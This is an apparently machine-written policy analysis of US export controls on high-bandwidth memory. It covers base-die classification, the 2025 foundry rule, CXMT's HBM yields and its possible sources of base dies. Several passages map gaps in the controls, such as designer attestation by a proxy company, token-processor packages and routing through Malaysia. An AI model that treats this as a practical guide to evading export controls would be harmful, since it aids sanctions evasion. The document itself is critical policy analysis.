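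Computing circuits are harder to classify. A designer might put arithmetic units in the base die to do some of the computing next to the data. The Bureau of Industry and Security clearly knew about such products, because when it reissued the text of item 3A090 in February 2025, it kept "in-memory processors" among the examples of chips that paragraphs a and b can cover. But it has not defined "dominant function". Memory takes up about twelve times as much area as logic in a twelve-layer stack, but a busy base die might use more power than the memory. The seller's description could support either classification.

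The choice would matter a great deal because the limits for processors are high. Paragraphs a and b set their limits by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Neither paragraph covers chips that score below 1,600. A chip working with 8-bit numbers stays below that score if it performs fewer than 200 trillion operations per second.

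Generating text for one conversation takes far less processing performance than the limit of 1,600. For every one-byte weight it reads, a chip performs one multiplication and one addition per conversation. At HBM4's standard 2.05 TB/s, that is about 4.1 trillion operations per second for each conversation. A base die could therefore handle nearly 50 conversations at once at full memory speed before reaching the limit, though heat under the DRAM would probably constrain the design well before then.

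A stack with a very useful processor in its base die could fall outside paragraphs a and b. If its dominant function were processing, it would also fall outside paragraph c, and a Chinese company could buy eight of them for one accelerator. The best counterargument is that a processor this weak, attached to memory this fast, is hard to describe as the main part of the product, and the bureau would probably agree. Still, exporters normally classify their own goods, and a definition of dominant function would leave them less room to choose the classification that suits them. For example, the bureau could treat any stack sold for use beside another processor as memory, whatever its base die can compute.

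A stack bonded directly on top of a large accelerator is a simpler case, because the whole product would be a processor, normally with high enough performance to fall under paragraph a.

### HBM that enters China inside other chips

Once HBM is part of a processor, paragraph c no longer applies to it. The bureau reasons that the controls on the finished product are sufficient. But those controls are based on processing performance, not memory, so a chip with modest processing performance and excellent memory can still pass them. Nvidia designed the H20 this way for China. Its total processing performance is 2,368, just below a limit of 2,400, and it has 96 gigabytes of HBM3. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, but the government began granting licences later that year.

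Some sellers seem to have used the same distinction between memory and processors to supply HBM for Chinese chips. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a critique of the controls, describes reports that several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors in late 2024 and early 2025. The packages appeared to comply with the rules, but buyers in China could easily remove the memory.

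AI Frontiers treats this as a loophole in the rule, but it looks at least as much like a failure of enforcement, because processing can hardly be the dominant function of a package whose processor is only for show. If so, the packages already needed a licence. The wording still helped the sellers, because the note requires permanent attachment when it includes HBM on a base die but not when it excludes HBM packaged with a processor. If the exclusion also required permanent attachment, a seller could not use it for memory that the buyer was meant to remove.

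AI Frontiers reports that SemiAnalysis believes this trade has stopped, because the revenues of the companies involved have returned to normal. That is reasonable evidence that those companies have stopped, but it would not reveal smaller shipments through others. The incentive to smuggle also remains strong, since foreign HBM is faster and more plentiful than China's own. AI Frontiers wants the bureau to warn chipmakers and packaging companies about orders in which the memory would be easy to remove, and to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies knowingly broke the rules.

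Either step would require staff. According to CSIS, the bureau has only a few hundred people to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. AI Frontiers urged Congress to approve the president's request to raise the bureau's budget by 60%, to $303 million. It also supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025. The bill would use fines for export violations to pay the people who reported them. This would improve enforcement of the HBM control without changing what the control covers.

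Timing was another weakness. US officials had signalled for nine months that a control on HBM was coming, and sellers then had four more weeks to comply. Chinese companies, including Huawei, used this time to build up large stocks. The bureau says such delays give companies time to classify their goods and adjust. AI Frontiers accepts that moving quickly can reduce allied support but thinks it is still worthwhile. For HBM, the critics have the better argument. Stacks are small, keep well and were the part that Chinese accelerator makers most needed, so even a short delay helped them.

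AI Frontiers also criticises gaps in the separate controls on memory-making equipment, which affect how soon China can make its own HBM.

### The position in December 2026

The central terms of the HBM control appear unchanged since December 2024. The threshold is still 2, the exception still ends at 3.3, and officials still refuse licences for Chinese companies by default. Most changes since then have concerned processors.

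The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted the United States to relax the HBM control as part of a trade deal. The US government does not appear to have agreed, and made its main concession on finished accelerators. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. This opened the way for Nvidia's H200 but does not appear to extend to HBM sold separately.

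A Chinese company can hope for a licence to buy an H200, which contains six stacks of HBM3E, but would expect a refusal if it asked for the six stacks alone. The policy makes sense if its main aim is to hold back Chinese chipmakers, because memory already built into an Nvidia product does little for Huawei's production. AI Frontiers reports that the government hoped H200 sales would draw Chinese customers away from Huawei, and argues that this strategy depends on strong HBM controls. If the aim is to limit China's total computing power, each H200 sold there works against it, whatever happens to its memory.

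A larger revision took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. HBM on its own is exempt, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The exemption does little to weaken the rule, because a data centre cannot use loose memory stacks. Morrison Foerster adds that the new rule keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The control of Korean HBM depends on that reach.

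The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. The requirement probably does not cover HBM, because the bureau added the five countries to a part of the regulations from which it had excluded HBM in 2024. If so, exporters can still send stacks to a packaging plant in Malaysia without a licence, unless they know that the memory is for a Chinese company or another restricted buyer. Malaysia is already a major destination for Korean HBM, and a plant there would be a plausible place to attach HBM to a token processor. The new requirement would not give officials a chance to examine the memory before it arrived.

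A temporary general licence for HBM, which lets exporters make certain shipments without applying each time, expires on 31 December 2026, and the bureau does not appear to have extended it. According to ArentFox Schiff, it allows companies from outside China to assemble, test and inspect products containing HBM at sites in China, on certain conditions. The exception for slower HBM has no end date, but it does not cover HBM3E or HBM4, so companies that do this work in China would have to apply for individual licences after the general licence expires. Officials presume approval for foreign-owned companies, so the likely result is paperwork and delay. The change would not affect the main route for SK hynix's HBM4, which does not pass through China.

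The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is due to end ten days later, on 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule in September 2025 to apply Entity List restrictions to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. It suspended the rule that November for a year as part of trade talks with China, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) set the current end date. The rule would add little for finished HBM, because the HBM control already applies to any company with a Chinese parent. It could matter more for a bare base die, which paragraph c does not cover. If the die is under US jurisdiction, the Entity List may be the main obstacle to its sale, and while the suspension lasts, a listed company may be able to buy the die through an unlisted subsidiary.

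## Whether a Chinese memory maker could order base dies from TSMC

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, wants to make HBM for Chinese accelerators. Since the US control on finished HBM stacks does not cover bare base dies, CXMT might try to buy base dies from TSMC and stack its own DRAM on them in China. Zakaria thought in late 2025 that export controls would probably allow this, but experts told him that TSMC might refuse the order because of geopolitical tensions.

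He was probably wrong about the law, at least for a 12 nm die that CXMT designs itself. Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required foundries to treat such a die as a controlled AI processor unless a company the US government trusts vouches for it. The rule could still allow dies designed by someone else. The experts' doubts that TSMC would be willing to take the order are easier to support.

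### The foundry rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule because foundries could not reliably tell which of their customers' chips were AI processors. The bureau had earlier told them to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But some chips with fewer transistors also exceeded the performance limits, and a customer could order small dies and have another company combine them in one package. Some contracts also barred foundries from analysing a customer's design. The bureau therefore based the rule on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which are easier to check.

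The rule covers logic chips made on a 16 or 14 nm or newer process, and all logic chips with non-planar transistors such as FinFETs. A foundry or packaging company exporting such a chip must presume that the chip falls under item 3A090.a, the category for the most powerful processors, and is meant for data centres. The company then needs a licence to export it to any destination, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in a correction in February 2025.

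There are three ways to overcome the presumption.

1. An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip's processing performance is below the limits. The bureau approved 33 designers by name when it issued the rule. Others can be authorised if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent company in China or another restricted country, and agree to let the foundry report on them.
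2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other restricted countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit in the second and third routes rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028, presumably by oversight. The limit for packages with HBM stays at 30 billion. Only logic dies made on the covered processes count toward the limit, so the DRAM in a stack is excluded.

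The rule does not exempt small chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked the bureau to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, and suggested limiting the exemption to chips without HBM if the bureau was worried about small chips packaged with memory. With that limit, the rule would still have covered base dies. The association also asked the bureau to exempt prototypes, which foundries often make in batches of a few hundred dies.

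### CXMT's order, step by step

Suppose CXMT designs a 12 nm base die of 140.8 square millimetres, the size used earlier for HBM4. TSMC makes it in Taiwan and ships the wafers to China, where CXMT stacks DRAM on the dies.

TSMC's 12 nm process uses FinFETs, so the rule covers the base die if it is a logic chip. The bureau did not define "logic integrated circuit" in the rule, and a base die does no calculation. But the HBM paragraph of the same item uses that term for the base die in a stack, so TSMC would have difficulty arguing that the term excludes base dies here.

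CXMT cannot vouch for its own design. It is not an approved designer, and its Chinese headquarters rules out both approval and authorisation.

The packaging routes fail too, although the die is small. If a 12 nm process fits about 34 million transistors into a square millimetre, a common estimate, the die has at most

34 million × 140.8 = 4.8 billion transistors,

less than a sixth of the limit. But the attestation must come from TSMC or an approved packaging company, and in this case CXMT does the packaging. TSMC could in principle stack CXMT's DRAM on the dies in Taiwan. The product would then be finished HBM, which the United States presumes it will not license for a Chinese company.

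TSMC would therefore need a licence for the bare dies, and would probably not get one. The case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) introduced in January covers only chips already on sale in the United States, so a base die made to order for CXMT would not qualify.

Under the rule, a foundry cannot rely on a customer's word about how to classify a chip, except through one of the three routes, even if everyone involved knows the die is not a processor. One passage appears to contain a drafting error. It requires foundries to presume that chips are controlled if the finished package is below the transistor limits, while the bureau's explanation refers to packages above them. The February 2025 correction repeated this wording. CXMT's die fails on either reading, because no trusted company can confirm the transistor count of the finished stack.

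TSMC's lawyers might still argue that US law does not apply. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips covers chips on the control list, which does not include a bare base die, and a presumption about goods under US control arguably cannot extend that control to a foreign chip that is not already under it. The bureau seems to have intended the presumption to reach such chips, because it added a note to the rule that refers foundries to it. A foundry that relied on this argument would risk a large fine.

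CXMT could avoid the foundry rule by ordering base dies on TSMC's older 28 nm or 22 nm processes, which use planar transistors and are outside the rule's scope. But such a die would be slower and use more power, and Chinese foundries can already make chips of that class, so CXMT would have little reason to go to TSMC.

### A base die that another company designs

The designer's attestation covers who designed the chip and how fast it calculates, but not who will buy it. A Taiwanese design company could therefore develop a base die to CXMT's specifications, become an authorised designer and truthfully attest that the die's total processing performance is zero. TSMC could then deliver the dies without a licence under this rule. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so the design company could classify the dies by their real properties when it sent them on to China.

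For base dies, this is the main gap in the rule. The bureau was looking for AI processors that customers had disguised as other products, so a base die that is honestly described passes.

But the US government would probably find out. TSMC must report each quarter on the covered chips it makes for authorised designers, and attach a vetting form. The form includes a question on whether any other party to the transaction is in China, and TSMC must investigate an unresolved "yes" as a red flag before going ahead.

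TSMC does not have to file these reports for approved designers such as MediaTek and Marvell. But a US government committee can remove a company from the approved list, and either company would be risking far more valuable business. Marvell, as an American company, would also face the restrictions on Americans who help Chinese plants make advanced chips. The January 2025 rule widened those restrictions for memory by lowering the density threshold for advanced DRAM to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre and adding any DRAM chip with more than 3,000 TSVs per die. HBM4 already far exceeded the earlier density threshold.

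It is also unclear who counts as the designer, because the rule does not define the term. CXMT would have to specify at least the positions of the TSVs, which must match its DRAM, and perhaps the test circuits. Officials could reasonably conclude that CXMT had designed the die with hired help, which would make the attestation worthless.

### The same die for SK hynix

The presumption also applies to the base dies that TSMC ships to SK hynix in South Korea, because they use the same class of process and the licence requirement is worldwide. The two cases differ in who can vouch for the dies. The original lists treat the memory makers as follows.

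| Company | Approved designer | Approved packaging company | Eligible to be an authorised designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | yes | no | already approved |
| Samsung | no | yes | yes |
| SK hynix | no | no | yes |
| CXMT | no | no | no |

SK hynix qualifies for authorisation because South Korea is one of the allied countries. It has to give TSMC the information for the quarterly reports and attest that its base die is below the performance limits. TSMC can then ship without a licence. SK hynix may need to explain some of its answers on the vetting form, which covers subsidiaries headquartered in China, because it has a large memory business there.

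This arrangement was due to become stricter on 13 April 2026. After that date, a company would have qualified as an authorised designer only if it had applied for full approval, and only for 180 days after applying. Six days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026. The broader form of authorisation therefore remains in force for now, as do the presumption, the packaging routes and the transistor limits.

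If SK hynix applied on the last day of 2026, its authorisation would run out on 29 June 2027 unless the bureau approved the application first. It is unclear how long the authorisation would last for companies that apply earlier. Read literally, the rule counts the 180 days from the application, so a company that applied in May 2026 would have used them up by the new deadline. But the bureau's summary suggests that applicants keep their status for 180 days after the deadline. The second reading is more sensible, since the first would penalise companies for applying early.

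The bureau will probably approve SK hynix. It expected the extension alone to add 20 approved designers, and refusing the largest HBM maker would hurt Nvidia. But if approval did not come in time, TSMC might need a US licence for every shipment of base dies to Korea, just as SK hynix was moving to HBM4E. This gives Washington a simple way to interrupt SK hynix's supply of base dies that it lacked when the company made its own.

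SK hynix could also apply to become an approved packaging company, but its product might then exceed the transistor limit. The limit applies to the "final packaged" chip, and the rule doesn't make clear whether that means the HBM stack or the accelerator that contains it. One stack with a 12 nm base die has about 4.8 billion transistors, so an accelerator with eight stacks would exceed the limit with the memory's roughly 38 billion alone, without counting the processor.

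A 3 nm base die could come close to the limit of 30 billion transistors on its own. A die of 140.8 square millimetres would reach it at a density of 213 million transistors per square millimetre, and estimates for TSMC's 3 nm processes are around 200 million or slightly more. The rule also lets companies estimate the actual number from the design file, and that number should be much lower for a die that is mostly wiring. But chipmakers fill empty areas with non-working "dummy" transistors to keep the surface even, and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the rule does not make clear whether these count.

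None of this should affect Nvidia's NVHBM. Nvidia is an approved designer, so if it counts as the designer of the base die, its attestation would cover the dies TSMC ships to all three memory makers.

### Doubts about enforcement

The worldwide licence requirement first appeared in another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce that regulation. In a letter to the bureau on 6 August 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), warned that foundries might conclude that the foundry rule had lapsed as well, and asked the bureau to confirm that the rule was still in force. To his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed it throughout.

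The doubt matters more for SK hynix than for CXMT. Without the worldwide requirement, TSMC could ship to Korea even if nobody had vouched for the die. Shipments to China would still need a licence, because an older requirement for China covers the same category of processors and does not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule. CXMT could not easily get around this by taking delivery in another country. According to Moolenaar's letter, the bureau issued guidance in May 2026 on the worldwide licence requirements for companies headquartered in China.

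### CXMT's place on US lists

The Pentagon put CXMT on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). The listing bars CXMT from US defence contracts but does not restrict commercial sales, according to The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list*. CXMT, which became China's most valuable listed company in August, sued that month to have its name removed, saying the listing had harmed its reputation and business.

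The Pentagon list would not make it illegal for TSMC to accept CXMT's order, but it might discourage TSMC from doing so. Sobolik, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says one purpose of the list is to warn private companies about the risks to their business and reputation.

The Commerce Department's Entity List has more legal force, and CXMT does not appear to be on it. Members of Congress have sought a listing since at least May 2025, when a letter published by the Office of Senator Schumer (2025) requested one and cited CXMT's progress in HBM. Moolenaar and Representative George Whitesides repeated the request in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*. AppleMagazine cites a Reuters report from June that the government had held off listing CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. In November, Senator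 Tom Cotton called for CXMT to be banned from the US market, according to Seyfferth (2026), *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*.

The memory shortage has made the decision harder. Apple and other American companies want to buy CXMT's chips because they cannot get enough from other suppliers. Moolenaar and Whitesides wrote their July letter mainly to oppose such purchases, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026).

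An ordinary Entity List entry for CXMT might not block base dies designed by another company, because a die made in Taiwan may fall outside US jurisdiction once a trusted designer has vouched for it. The Schumer letter also asked the government to apply the foreign direct product rule to CXMT. A broad version of the rule, like the one for Huawei, would cover almost any chip TSMC could make for CXMT, regardless of its process or designer.

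### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan's government could also stop the order. Under the Foreign Trade Act, companies need a permit to export strategic high-tech goods, and the government keeps its own list of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply with such goods without one. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry. It could also add CXMT or tighten its rules on base dies, even if Washington were willing to allow the sale. A Taiwanese permit would not exempt TSMC from needing a US licence.

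### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

Dies that TSMC sells to one Chinese company can end up at another that is barred from ordering them. In October 2024, TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key processor die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators, although US rules had barred Huawei from using TSMC since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the dies as if for its own products and passed them to Huawei.

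The House Select Committee on China, citing SemiAnalysis, puts the wafers' value at roughly $500 million and the number of dies in the millions. TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion, twice what it earned from the sales, and has stopped working with other companies over similar concerns. The US government issued the foundry rule in response to the same affair.

TSMC could say that Sophgo had deceived it, but that defense would be hard to make for a base die. TSMC forms the TSVs itself, and a large die with thousands of TSVs in the middle and a wide PHY has few other uses. TSMC would therefore know from the start that it was supplying parts for HBM, and could hardly claim otherwise if the dies later turned up beneath the memory in a Huawei accelerator.

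The order would also be worth very little to TSMC. Even at $20,000 a wafer, base dies for five million stacks a year, a generous assumption for CXMT, would bring in about $224 million, or 0.14% of TSMC's revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate. A penalty like the one TSMC faces over Sophgo would exceed four years of those sales, and TSMC would have to justify the order to the American customers who provide most of its revenue.

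## CXMT's path from HBM3E to HBM4

If CXMT cannot buy base dies from TSMC, it will have to make them itself or find a Chinese foundry. It does not face that choice until HBM4. The three large HBM makers all use their own base dies in HBM3E, and CXMT can do the same, so its present difficulties come from other parts of the stack.

CXMT had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which put it fourth. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) forecasts that it will process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, not far behind Micron's 385,000. Very few of CXMT's wafers go to HBM. The paper estimates about 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, and forecasts nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027.

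### What CXMT has said and what others report

CXMT has said almost nothing about HBM. Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the company's listing prospectus. When the shares began trading in July 2026, *3万亿长鑫，“第四把椅子”能坐多久？* (袁振商业笔记, 2026) noted that CXMT had disclosed nothing clear about mass production of HBM3 or its approval by customers. The claims below about CXMT's HBM therefore come from unnamed sources and analysts.

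Wang and colleagues reported in June that CXMT was still struggling to supply eight-layer HBM3 stacks steadily and was having more trouble with twelve-layer ones. They thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3, because its customers wanted something more competitive for 2027.

The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported by 1 September that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, meaning production before the process is fully qualified. The Chinese AI processor designers Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing the parts and could use them in products in 2027 if the tests went well.

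*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays further details that Reuters reported on 28 October from two people familiar with the matter. Only 20% to 30% of the output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. CXMT had sent customers a standard design and an updated one meant to improve yield, and planned limited production within two months. One source said that in tests the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E.

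The most optimistic estimate came from the investment bank Morgan Stanley on 5 December. Its analysts believe that CXMT began mass production in November with a yield of about 40% and aims for 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027, according to 林 (2026), *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*. Two days earlier, the Japanese bank Nomura had estimated a yield of about 25%.

| Estimate | Product | Yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
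| Wang and colleagues, June | HBM3, eight layers | about 25% | the firm's own model |
| Reuters, October | HBM3E | 20–30% | two unnamed people |
| Nomura, early December | HBM | about 25% after final testing | analysts' estimate |
| Morgan Stanley, 5 December | HBM3E | about 40% | analysts' checks |

The two banks may have measured different things, since Nomura's figure counts stacks that passed the final test and Morgan Stanley's may not. Morgan Stanley also expects CXMT's 2027 output to supply about 800,000 accelerators, which seems low for a 40% yield. If CXMT's HBM wafers rise steadily from 30,000 to 55,000 a month during 2027, it will process about 510,000 that year. At 523 dies of 121 square millimetres per wafer, that is enough for 22 million twelve-layer stacks before losses. At eight stacks each, 800,000 accelerators need only 6.4 million, which implies a yield of 29%. The implied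 yield would be somewhat higher after allowing for the months between starting a wafer and finishing a stack, and lower if the stacks have eight layers. Morgan Stanley may assume fewer wafers, which would also raise the implied yield. Until CXMT publishes a figure, 25% to 30% seems the safer assumption.

Low initial yields are not unusual. 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, cites a Chinese report that Samsung and SK hynix had yields of only 10% to 20% when they began making HBM3E in 2024, although neither company publishes such figures. As of 25 November, no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, and wafers that CXMT started that month would not yet have become finished stacks. CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan Shanghai plant for stacking and packaging HBM has slipped from mid-2026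 to the end of the year.

If profit were the only consideration, CXMT would probably wait. Wang and colleagues calculate that it gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM, at better margins. But Chinese accelerator makers cannot get enough memory, and some pay several times the normal price for foreign HBM through unofficial channels, according to Popa. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to press CXMT to use more wafers for HBM.

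### Where three-quarters of the dies go

The model by Wang and colleagues divides the losses into two stages. About 35% of the DRAM dies pass the test that CXMT performs on the wafer, and about 70% of eight-layer stacks survive assembly. The share of dies that end up in a working stack is therefore

0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245, or about 25%.

The first test is essential because if CXMT stacked eight untested dies, the chance that all eight worked would be 0.35⁸, or about one in 4,400.

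Losses in the second stage grow with the number of layers. If each bond succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* layers succeed with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 96% | 72% | 61% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |

A 70% yield over eight layers corresponds to about 95.6% per layer. At the same per-layer rate, the yield over twelve layers would be 0.70^(12/8), or about 59%, and the overall yield would fall to about 21%. Thinner dies warp and crack more easily, so the actual twelve-layer yield could be lower.

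Low DRAM die yield appears to be a bigger obstacle for CXMT's HBM than stacking, based on figures from Wang and colleagues, although they call stacking the major obstacle. Perfect stacking would raise the overall yield from 25% to only 35%. Raising the die yield to 85%, the low end of what they consider normal for a mature process of this class, would bring the overall yield to 60% even if CXMT's stacking yield stayed the same. Their judgement makes more sense for taller stacks, where assembly is harder and each failure destroys more good dies.

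Stacking also depends more on experience than on machines that China cannot buy. Zakaria found in late 2025 that US controls did not restrict the bonding machines used for HBM. He reported that CXMT was adopting SK hynix's method of bonding all the layers at once, though Wang and colleagues consider this unsettled. The method conducts heat well but is worse at keeping thin dies flat. SK hynix developed its moulding compound over years with the Japanese company Namics, which supplies it exclusively. Some Chinese sources name the domestic company Huahai Chengke as CXMT's supplier. If so, the two companies will have to adapt the compound to CXMT's process, much as SK hynix and Namics did for theirs.

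TSVs look like the smallest problem. Zakaria says they are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 deep. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC advertises an etching machine that can make holes 1 micrometre wide and several hundred deep. AMEC may be overstating what the machine can do, but Zakaria also notes that CXMT's TSV capacity already rivals that of the leading memory makers.

### DRAM without EUV

Samsung and SK hynix call their successive DRAM processes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, each with smaller memory cells than the last. HBM4 uses DRAM made on 1b or 1c. EUV lithography prints the finest patterns in one exposure, but EUV machines cannot legally be sold to China, so CXMT uses older DUV machines and builds up fine patterns in several steps. In late 2025, Zakaria thought CXMT could reach 1b this way, because Micron had, but would stall at 1c.

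CXMT announced on 20 September 2026 that its fifth-generation process, G5, had entered mass production. The company told Zhang and Tao (*Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*, 2026) that the half-pitch of G5's active area was 11.95 nanometres. The half-pitch is half the distance between repeating lines in the silicon that holds the cells' transistors. 虎嗅's *长鑫科技G5宣布量产，看点何在？* (2026) gives SK hynix's dimensions as 12 to 13 nanometres for 1b and 11 to 12 for 1c, with four to six layers printed by EUV. On that measure G5 is comparable to 1c, although Wang and colleagues classed it with 1a before the announcement.

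One dimension of one structure does not settle which is right. CXMT also says that a G5 wafer holds at least 50% more dies of equal capacity than a wafer of the previous generation, before yield losses. CXMT has not disclosed G5's yield. If it were only two-thirds of the older process's, a 50% gain would disappear (1.5 × ⅔ = 1). Even on established products, CXMT's costs are higher than its competitors'. Wang and colleagues put the gap at more than 30% per bit for DDR5, the current standard for computer memory. Still, G5 is real evidence that CXMT can advance beyond 1b without EUV, though the lack of EUV now looks likely to lower its yield and raise its costs.

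CXMT is also working on a smaller memory cell at the same line width. In today's DRAM, a cell occupies 6F², where F is the smallest feature the process can print. Standing the transistor upright reduces this to 4F², so the same area holds 50% more cells. *长鑫科技官宣，重大突破* (赵, 2026) reports that CXMT's president, Cao Kanyu, promised a server memory module with such cells by the end of 2026. *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026) reports that at a circuit conference in February 2027, CXMT will describe a 32-gigabit chip with upright transistors and two wafers bonded copper to copper. The conference accepts only designs that their makers have built and measured, but a working chip can still be years from good yields.

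As far as anyone outside CXMT can tell, none of this has reached HBM. The first G5 products are memory chips for phones. An HBM die is larger and has to perform better, so its yield on the same process will probably be lower.

### Four sources for an HBM4 base die

CXMT could make the base die on its own DRAM process. Micron did this for HBM4 and reached over 11 Gb/s per wire, so using a DRAM process does not by itself rule out a fast base die. CXMT also has some relevant experience. 虎嗅 reports that a Xiaomi phone runs CXMT's LPDDR6 memory at up to 12.8 Gb/s per pin, well above the 8 Gb/s that the HBM4 standard requires. But a phone memory chip has only a few dozen data pins, while an HBM4 base die has to drive 2,048 wires at once from a small area under a stack of warm DRAM. Power and wiring are likely to limit the die before per-wire speed does.

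G5 should help here because it uses high-k metal gates, whose materials make the transistors around the memory cells faster and reduce the current they leak. A base die consists almost entirely of transistors like these. Zakaria had reported that CXMT was struggling to introduce high-k metal gates. At SK hynix, the gates contributed to a 33% gain in speed and a 21% saving in power.

Base dies would use a small share of the wafers. If 35% of its DRAM dies work, CXMT needs about 34 die sites to get the twelve working dies for one stack. One good base die would need 1.1 sites at a 90% yield, or about 3% of the wafers. That share would rise to about 7% if CXMT solved its DRAM yield problem.

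A Chinese foundry could make the base die on a 14 or 12 nm process. SMIC has made 14 nm chips since 2019, using the same general type of transistor as TSMC's 12 nm process. SK hynix's 12 nm base die exceeds 10 Gb/s, so it would not be very surprising if a SMIC die met the standard's 8 Gb/s. SMIC would have to form the TSVs partway through its process, as TSMC does, or send the wafers to another plant that could etch them from the back. It would also need an HBM4 PHY designed for its own transistors, and nobody seems to have shown one publicly.

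SMIC's 7 nm process would allow a faster and cooler die. But SMIC also uses that process to make Huawei's Ascend accelerators, and Zakaria says the company can't get much beyond 7 nm without very poor yields. As with TSMC's newer nodes, much of the benefit of smaller circuits would be wasted. The process would make more sense for a custom base die that contains the memory controller.

TSMC or Samsung could supply the best base die, but CXMT would probably need a US licence for a 12 nm part and would not get one. Samsung would also be helping a competitor.

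Rough estimates for each choice are below. The wafer numbers are based on an assumed 6.4 million good stacks a year, enough for 800,000 accelerators.

| Source | Speed per wire | Yield of the base die | Wafers a month | Time to volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's DRAM process | 6.4–10 Gb/s | about 90% | 2,300 of its own | 1–2 years |
| SMIC, 14 or 12 nm | 8–10 Gb/s | 85–90% | 2,300–2,400 | 1.5–3 years |
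| SMIC, 7 nm | 10 Gb/s or more | 70–85% | 2,400–2,900, in competition with Ascend | 1.5–3 years |
| Foreign foundry, 12 nm or newer | over 10 Gb/s | over 90% | no difficulty | 1.5–3 years after an unlikely licence |

CXMT will most likely start by making the base die on its own process. It controls the schedule and the TSV layout, and it can accept a result that Nvidia would reject. Even at 6.4 Gb/s, the speed of ordinary HBM3, HBM4's 2,048 data wires would carry 1.64 TB/s, a fifth below the HBM4 standard but a third more than the fastest HBM3E. Chinese accelerator makers do not have to follow the standard, and Wang and colleagues expect CXMT and Huawei to use custom designs that make up for slower memory.

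### What a 7 nm base die would cost in Ascend processors

SMIC's 7 nm lines are poorly suited to making base dies, as shown by the example of an accelerator like Huawei's Ascend 910C, with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. SMIC doesn't publish its 7 nm yield or capacity, so the example rests on assumptions. The assumed area of each processor die is 665 square millimetres, a common estimate, and the assumed yield is 30%.

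By the formula used earlier for base dies, a wafer holds 80 of these processor dies. If 24 work, one wafer supplies 12 accelerators.

The base die should yield better because it is much smaller. If defects fall at random with density *D*, a die of area *A* escapes them with probability

*Y* = e^(−*DA*).

A yield of 30% on 6.65 square centimetres implies 0.18 defects per square centimetre. A base die of 1.408 square centimetres would then yield about 78%, so about 346 of the 446 dies on a wafer would work. At the stacking yield calculated above, about 59% of those would end up in a good twelve-layer stack, giving about 202 stacks, enough for 25 accelerators.

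One hundred wafers of 7 nm capacity could therefore supply

- processor dies for 1,200 accelerators, if the base dies come from elsewhere, or
- processor dies and base dies for about 810, if both come from these lines.

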